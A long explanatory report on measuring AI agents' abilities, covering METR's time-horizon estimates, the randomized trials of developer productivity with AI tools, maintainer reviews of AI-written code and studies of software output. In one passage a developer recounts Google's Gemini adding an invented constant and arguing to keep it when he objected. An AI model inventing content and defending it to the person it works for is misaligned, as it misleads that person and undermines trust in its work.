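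Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve in a similar way. In a March 2026 research note, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, the next Anthropic model, on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change could only improve the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves give recent models 80% horizons up to double the original estimates. Doubling Opus 4.5's would give 54 minutes, still well short of the 93 minutes that a constant failure rate implies.

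### From four minutes to a working week

METR has revised its estimates twice. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the fitting software, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve slightly too flat. The penalty had raised the strongest models' 50% horizons and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent.

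The table gives METR's estimates for leading models. Most of the figures on the newer suite are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which came out after the correction. The older figures predate the correction.

| Model | Released | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | newer | 4 min | |
| o1 | December 2024 | newer | 40 min | |
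| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | older | 59 min | 15 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | older | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | older | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | newer | about 3 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | newer | about 6 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | newer | about 12 h | over 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | newer | about 16 h or more | about 4 h |

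The figure for o3 is lower than the original paper's 110 minutes, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. Kwa wrote that the error bars had usually been a factor of about two in each direction. For Opus 4.5 they ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The doubling time depends mostly on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days from the whole series and 143 days from the 2024 models alone, but they had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on few models. The January 2026 revision gave about 131 days for the period since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning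 took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

These rates are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if METR's human times were too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

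An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR holds. Kwa passed on a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR systematically misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

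### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. None of the tasks in the January 2026 suite takes longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The 95 percent confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

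A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.5 had usually failed and Opus 4.6 usually solved. Training on the public tasks would produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

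Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR found that 80 percent of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the longest estimates are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve those tasks.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The chart still ended there in mid-August. In METR's next major update, on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on a wider set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information, as summarised by Faisal (2026)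 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The doubling time was about 110 days, so the slowdown that the forum post expected had not yet appeared.

This was faster than most people close to the measurements had expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours, a full working week. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

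### What the trend shows about 2025

The horizon grew faster in 2025 than its long-run trend, whereas one would expect slower growth if agents had run into a limit of current methods. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February, the trend would have taken the best model to 1 hour 42 minutes by August and about 2 hours 30 minutes by late November. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly twice the expected length in November. The error bars are wide enough that 2025 may only have been on trend, but nothing suggests that it fell short.

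The models also got better at avoiding some of the mistakes that made agents fail. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, though it was failing at harder tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post accompanying the paper, the researchers wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The ability to string actions together grew from model to model without anyone adding a new component for it.

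It is less clear how much progress a doubling represents. Gregory Lewis, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argued that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. METR addresses this by converting scores into human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this conversion by estimating how difficulty for AI changes with the time people need, and found that a 30-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

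This correction mostly affects the earlier years. GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40 are near opposite ends of the flat stretch, so the tenfold rise between them probably overstates the progress made in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the leading models went from one hour to almost five, a range where difficulty rises steadily with human time, so that year's growth is among the better-supported on the chart.

The trend is evidence against the claim that longer software tasks require an ability current methods cannot produce. If they did, the time horizon should have levelled off at the length where tasks begin to need that ability, but it did not level off at any length METR could measure. However, METR's tasks do not test some of the abilities in dispute. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, so an agent never has to remember what a colleague told it last week. An agent that could not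 learn on the job could therefore still have a time horizon of a month.

### How METR's tasks differ from a job

Nathan Witkin wrote in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the publication Transformer, that the chart "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He objected that METR had timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks were unrealistic. For the second point he could quote METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty.

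Kwa and colleagues had tried to find out how much such differences matter by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This answers part of Witkin's objection, since messiness appears to lower the horizon without slowing its growth. However, even the messiest tasks in the suite had to be scorable by a program, and agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole.

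METR's horizons also depend on whom it timed, and those people were new to each project, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task on METR's scale in 7 to 24 minutes. A five-hour horizon seems to conflict with an agent that could not hold down a job largely because people read the horizon as five hours of an experienced employee's work.

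The horizon also varies between kinds of work. Kwa reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and using it. For a model at Opus 4.5's level, that would mean 3 to 7 minutes. These METR measurements support Karpathy's claim that agents could not use computers properly. But METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, which suggests that agents were further behind at computer use but still improving.

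### Objections to the 50 percent threshold

When METR published the result for Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that an agent that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and that METR had no data for success rates of 95 or 99 percent. He also noted that the chart covers only software, and doubted that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

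METR agrees with much of this. Kwa wrote that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, because some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over. Even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa still defends the slope of the trend and the rough date at which it reaches a month of work.

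Marcus also argued that much of the improvement came from conventional software that developers had combined with the models, such as code interpreters, automatic checks and better harnesses. He took this as evidence that enlarging language models is not enough. He may be right, but if agents improved so quickly because developers added known kinds of tools, it is harder to argue that the failures of 2025 reflected a gap that would take ten years to close.

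A fixed success rate can also make models look worse relative to people than they are, because people fail at long tasks too, as Ord noted. The table compares people's success rates with those of two models. The models' rates are calculated from the formula and each model's published 50% and 80% horizons.

| | 90-minute tasks | 12-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | over 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 40% | 7% |
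| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 66% | 37% |

In nine months the best model went from well behind these people to ahead of them at both lengths, while its 80% horizon rose only from 15 minutes to 27. If a model succeeds more often than people on short tasks and its success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, people never overtake it, and a horizon defined by comparison with people becomes infinite. A commenter under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the slope of the models' curves had basically caught up with the human slope by Claude 4.5, but considered the slopes too noisy to extrapolate and preferred to extend the ordinary time horizon.

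The human data is the weak part of this argument. According to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, so METR ignored failed attempts when it estimated task lengths. Only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. An employee with a reason to finish would do better, so the comparison makes the models look stronger than they would next to a company's own staff. It does show that a 50 percent success rate on a long task is better than it sounds.

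### Horizons on companies' own work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how often agents complete the tasks their researchers give them. The agents reached 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

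Some of this gap was predictable, because the companies' researchers know their own projects well. If METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, that would explain a large part of the gap. It would leave a factor of roughly two to eight, which could come from messier work, vaguer requests or errors in the extrapolation.

The more interesting disagreement is over how fast the horizon grows. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Drawing METR's curve through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80%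 horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

Two data points are weak evidence for a curve, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the result fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. On real work, the range of tasks that agents could sometimes complete grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark suggests, but the range they could complete reliably grew much less.

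METR has also started to measure work that has no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget up to which an agent improves something more cheaply than a person can. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that each further 1 percent of speed costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the program about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, respectively. Agents of 2025 could thus finish multi-hour software tasks with clear goals and still contribute nothing to a project where most ideas fail.

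The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on these than on coding. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study of reliability, as saying the results did not surprise him. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a research idea is worth pursuing than one that checks whether code runs.

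## The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

Besides measuring how long a task agents could finish alone, METR tested how much AI tools helped people at work. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some of their ordinary tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took them 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed the tools had saved them time.

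### Real tasks and a coin flip

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited people who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 sets of changes to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

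Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, each meant to take at most two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. The coin flips allowed AI on 136 of the 246 tasks.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most worked in Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR supplied the subscriptions and a short live training session. For each task, the developer submitted a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. Developers reported how long they worked before the review and how long they worked after it, and usually recorded their screens.

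Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI. In one, programmers worked 56 percent faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work and probably similar to much of the models' training data. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done, because a model may write wordier code. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by using real tasks, defining them in advance and measuring how long they took.

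The coin flip determined only whether developers were allowed to use AI. In about a sixth of the AI-allowed recordings that METR labelled in detail, they used none. The trial therefore measured the effect of having the tools available. It is not obvious why that would slow developers down, since they could stop using a tool when they noticed it wasting time.

### Estimating the effect

Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the tasks:

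log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise, and ε covers everything else that affected the time. Because the equation uses logarithms, having AI available multiplies the expected time by e^β. The 19 percent slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

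The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the other tasks 106 minutes. The raw average completion times differ by 34 percent, and the equation uses the forecasts to remove the part of that difference that comes from difficulty. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced them.

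The 95 percent confidence interval is 2 to 39 percent, so the true slowdown could be negligible or severe. A method that accounted for the choice of developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Four other estimators gave similar results, and the slowdown stayed between 14 and 23 percent even under extreme assumptions about the tasks that had not been reviewed by the end of the trial.

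### What the developers believed

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table compares their average predictions with the developers' own estimates.

| Estimate | Change in task time | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
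| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated well with the actual times (about 0.6 both with and without AI). They could also roughly tell which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected smaller savings. But their forecasts of the savings were too optimistic across nearly the whole range.

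In a note on how it communicates its research, METR wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway from the trial than AI slowing developers down. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval is a slowdown of 2 percent, far from the 20 percent saving that developers believed they had made. METR also expected the misjudgement to hold in more settings than the slowdown. It still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, partly because the result was in tension with its own work on time horizons, and playing it down would have favoured what its researchers already believed.

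The recordings suggest one reason why slower work can feel faster. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. People who judge speed by effort would then overestimate the time saved.

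### The candidate causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first is developers' over-optimism about the tools. A developer who wrongly believes that a tool is saving time has no reason to stop using it, which explains how an optional tool could slow developers down.

Another explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects well. AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks for which they needed no documentation. It could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code is saved to a project's history, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

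Becker and colleagues also blame the size and complexity of the projects. Developers reported that the tools made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, and one said that a large restructuring introduced as many errors as it fixed.

The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's code suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an approach with AI before deleting everything and starting again by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. When they could use AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their working time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

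The tools also lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a line of code had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, but the model had no access to that history. Another compared AI to a new contributor to the project.

The evidence on the other 16 causes was unclear or negative:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment encouraged overuse of AI | Some developers said so, but the data show no clear effect | Unclear |
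| The tasks were untypical | They were ordinary work, but on the short side | Unclear |
| Developers did more on each task with AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, which could be chance; those who noticed doing more slowed down less | Unclear |
| Developers chose the order of their tasks | Nobody reported a pattern | Unclear |
| Keen AI users stayed away from the trial | Possible, though nobody raised it during recruitment | Unclear |
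| Developers traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Unclear |
| Developers submitted worse first versions with AI | Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, which could be chance | Unclear |
| Developers used the tools badly | Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest | Unclear |
| The tools were slow to respond | Waiting took 4% of working time | Unclear |
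| Better prompting or more computing power would have helped | Untested | Unclear |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers with a comparable editor in both conditions were 24% slower | Unlikely |
| Developers broke the rules | AI appeared in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks without permission | Unlikely |
| Developers abandoned some tasks | Those who finished all their assigned tasks were 21% slower | Unlikely |
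| The reported times were wrong | Recordings gave 25%, against 24% for reported times on the same tasks | Unlikely |
| The statistical method produced the result | Other methods gave similar results | Unlikely |
| The models were out of date | Most were leading models of the time | Unlikely |

Becker and colleagues warn against relying much on any single row, because the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of it. The rows about errors in the experiment are the most useful because they make it hard to dismiss the slowdown as a mistake, though they don't explain it.

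### Weak tools, difficult settings or too little practice

The trial is sometimes taken as proof that the AI tools of 2025 did not work, and it partly supports that reading, since developers threw away most of what the tools wrote. But developers used Cursor's agent mode on only 55 percent of the tasks where AI was allowed, and on the rest they used chat, autocomplete or no AI. The trial also measured people working with a tool, so it is weak evidence of what an agent could do alone.

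Becker and colleagues put more weight on the setting. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years already knows where a change belongs and can make it quickly, so a tool can save them less time. They wrote that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

Domenic Denicola, the sole active maintainer of jsdom, wrote an essay about taking part in the trial. Jsdom imitates much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. A performance investigation that he expected to take half an hour took over four hours, and a large batch of tests that he expected to write in one hour took more than four. He did not attribute these overruns to bad luck, because he had also misjudged the tasks he did without AI, overestimating some and underestimating others.

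The agent did not follow conventions that were clear from neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. He could get three or four good tests in a row by refining his instructions, but then the output would go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would restart the session and paste the instructions back in. Google's Gemini model kept adding a constant that is not in the relevant web standard, with an invented value of 16, and produced arguments for keeping it when he objected. A new human contributor would also have got the conventions wrong at first, but would have remembered the corrections the next day.

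Others blamed the slowdown on a lack of practice. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and the only one reported to have more than 50 hours' experience with it worked about 25 percent faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him moved the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero. Denicola, who had little experience with agents, found agent mode easy to learn, so he doubted that practice mattered much.

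Quentin Anthony, who finished his tasks 38 percent faster with AI, gave a similar explanation, based more on judgement than familiarity. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reported his view that people keep trying with a model because it seems close to a solution. He limits the time he spends with a model, starts new conversations often and chooses different models for different jobs. These habits may have helped him, but he was one of 16 developers, four of whom were faster with AI. With only about 15 tasks each, some developers would come out well ahead by chance.

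These explanations are compatible, and none shows that current methods lack an ability. A tool that wrote acceptable code on the first attempt would have saved time even for experts in old projects, but the trial cannot show whether building one requires a new idea or a better version of the same kind of model. Becker and colleagues thought that more reliable or better-prompted AI could speed up these same developers. Denicola expected the bigger gain to come from running several agents at once, so that he could review one agent's work while another was stuck. The trial did not measure this, because its developers did one task at a time.

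### Code that passes tests and code fit to merge

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of METR's hour-long tasks, yet people using it on tasks of similar length got slower. To find out why, METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an agent working alone, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness. METR described this test in its *Research Update* (2025), published that August. The people who originally did the tasks had taken 1.3 hours on average.

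The agent's code passed the human-written tests in 38 percent of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's time-horizon curve for this model predicts about 43 percent for tasks of that length, so by this measure the tasks were no harder than METR's benchmark. But the researchers read 15 of the submissions and found that none was ready to merge into the project without substantial further work.

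Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three broke the projects' rules on formatting and similar matters. One still had a fault in its main function. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each of these four up to standard, about a third of the time the original authors took for the whole task. The estimated average across all 15 was 42 minutes.

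This explains much of the conflict between the two METR results, but not all of it. A developer who could finish an agent's draft in 42 minutes would still save time on a 78-minute task. However, the estimates were rough, and the researchers made them with the finished human solution in front of them. A developer on a live task also has to write the prompt, wait, work out what is wrong with the result and decide whether to keep it. In the trial, this extra work took more time than the AI tools saved.

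A larger study in March 2026 covered five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as they would ordinary pull requests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To gauge the maintainers' strictness, METR included 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34 percent, for example, would become 50 percent.

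After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Their progress also seemed almost 10 points a year slower, but this finding is weak and loses statistical significance when the sample includes only models that led the field at release.

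The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions changed from one model generation to the next. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had far fewer solutions that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. One would expect these gains from a technology that is getting better at the whole job, with the finishing touches coming last. The models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR did not claim to have found a limit on their abilities.

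Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI pointed out in an article on coding benchmarks that the tests attached to a pull request can be too strict, because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this problem in 27 of its issues and found it in one. In its sample, at least, tests overstated the models' ability much more often than they understated it.

In its August update, METR suggested that the gap exists because the automatic scoring used in reinforcement learning does not easily capture qualities such as clear documentation. If models can learn to judge documentation and style well enough to supply the scores, current methods could be enough to train agents for these qualities. Otherwise, agents might keep getting better at passing tests while leaving much of the remaining work to people.

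### The repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
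| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For returning developers, the estimated effect of AI went from tasks taking a fifth longer to taking almost a fifth less time within a year, but the size of this change is uncertain. Both confidence intervals for the second trial include zero, and the interval for returning developers overlaps with that of the first trial. The ten who came back also may not have been typical of the original 16.

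METR (2026) published the figures in February but warned that they were unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

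A trial can miss a speedup if developers hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time for three of them by 80 percent and make no difference to the other seven. Using AI on all ten would cut the total time by 24 percent, but if the developer holds back those three, the trial would measure no effect. METR therefore regards its estimates as probably a lower limit on how much AI sped these developers up.

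That argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI will help with, even though they judged its benefits badly in the first trial. That trial also partly supports the assumption, because developers ranked the tasks correctly despite overestimating the savings. The tasks they held back in the second trial were probably ones where AI would have saved a lot of time, though less than they thought.

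Other problems have a less clear effect on the result. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Counting all the time until the agent finished would overstate how long work with AI takes, while counting only the minutes spent typing instructions would leave out the effort of switching between tasks. Some also said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the group without AI would look faster than it was, and AI would look less helpful.

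Readers have both overstated and understated the results of METR's repeat of the trial. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented it as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the developers from the original trial as essentially unchanged, although METR's figures went from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster. METR concluded from the data and from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but the trial could not determine by how much.

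The design worked in early 2025 but failed within a year because it depended on people being willing to work without AI. METR proposed shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and surveys. In the first of these surveys to be published, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive display of data that would otherwise not have been worth the time, and counting the hours saved on it would exaggerate the benefit.

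Survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The first trial is a reason to treat such estimates with caution. Its developers believed AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20 percent when it had increased it by 19 percent, so the tasks took almost one and a half times as long as they thought. If the survey's respondents misjudged their work by the same proportion, and if value behaves like speed, a reported gain of 1.4 times would correspond to a slight loss, and a gain of 2 times to a time saving of about a quarter. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI that badly.

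### More code, fewer releases

Studies of developers' ordinary work don't need to recruit people willing to give up AI, but they measure output, which the first trial was designed to avoid. The most extensive one, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows software from the first line of code to the published product. It tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and used data on their use of AI tools to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not.

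Automatic completion raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But projects increased by only 50 percent, and releases, which are finished versions that people can use, by 30 percent. In app stores, the researchers found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total usage.

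Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI did not speed up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. A common formula for output shows how strong this limit is. If AI work A and human work H count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ A^−3 + ½ H^−3)^(−1/3).

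If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. If A then rises by 180 percent to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is close to the observed 30 percent increase in releases. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase in commits may reflect people taking up AI at the start of a busy project.

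Human review is one likely bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had given its engineers a "2x" mandate. AI-written pull requests took 22 percent longer from start to finish than other pull requests by the same person in the same month, after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the delay came from waiting for reviewers rather than from extra repairs. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company also began to approve some changes automatically.

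Companies that sell tools to software teams report similar figures. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. O'Reilly cites CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests new code. Across 28 million runs, activity rose 59 percent, but for the median team, 7 percent less code reached the main version of the product. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Both companies have a commercial interest in the problems they describe, and neither set of figures comes from a controlled experiment.

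Unreliable agents partly cause these bottlenecks, because people have to check all of the code when they cannot tell which parts are wrong. The company with the 2x mandate reduced human review anyway, and the saving will last only if its automatic reviewers catch the mistakes people used to catch.

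## The capabilities said to be missing

In the developer trial, Denicola sometimes had to restart his agent and paste his instructions in again, because the agent retained nothing from one session to the next. Karpathy and others blamed many of the 2025 failures on this inability to learn on the job. They also said that agents could not operate ordinary software, did badly at work unlike their training data, and learned by a wasteful method. Each of these gaps could have caused some of the failures, and results from 2026 provide some evidence about whether more training of the same kind could close them.

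### Learning on the job

A language model can hold information in its weights or in its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, which are the same in every conversation and normally stay fixed after release. The context window holds the text the model is working with, such as instructions, open files and the results of its last actions. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published by Patel, Karpathy called the information in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and compared the context window to working memory. A model that answers questions about a book from its weights gets things roughly right, but it does much better with the chapter pasted in.

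Patel compared how much Meta's Llama 3 stores per token (a short piece of text) in its weights and in its context window. The model learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and the weights of its 70-billion-parameter version store about 0.07 bits for each. A token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much.

A model's context window empties when the session ends. Karpathy compared this with people, who build up a context while awake and seem to distil part of it into the brain during sleep. Models have no such phase. He imagined one in which the model would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train on that material, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user.

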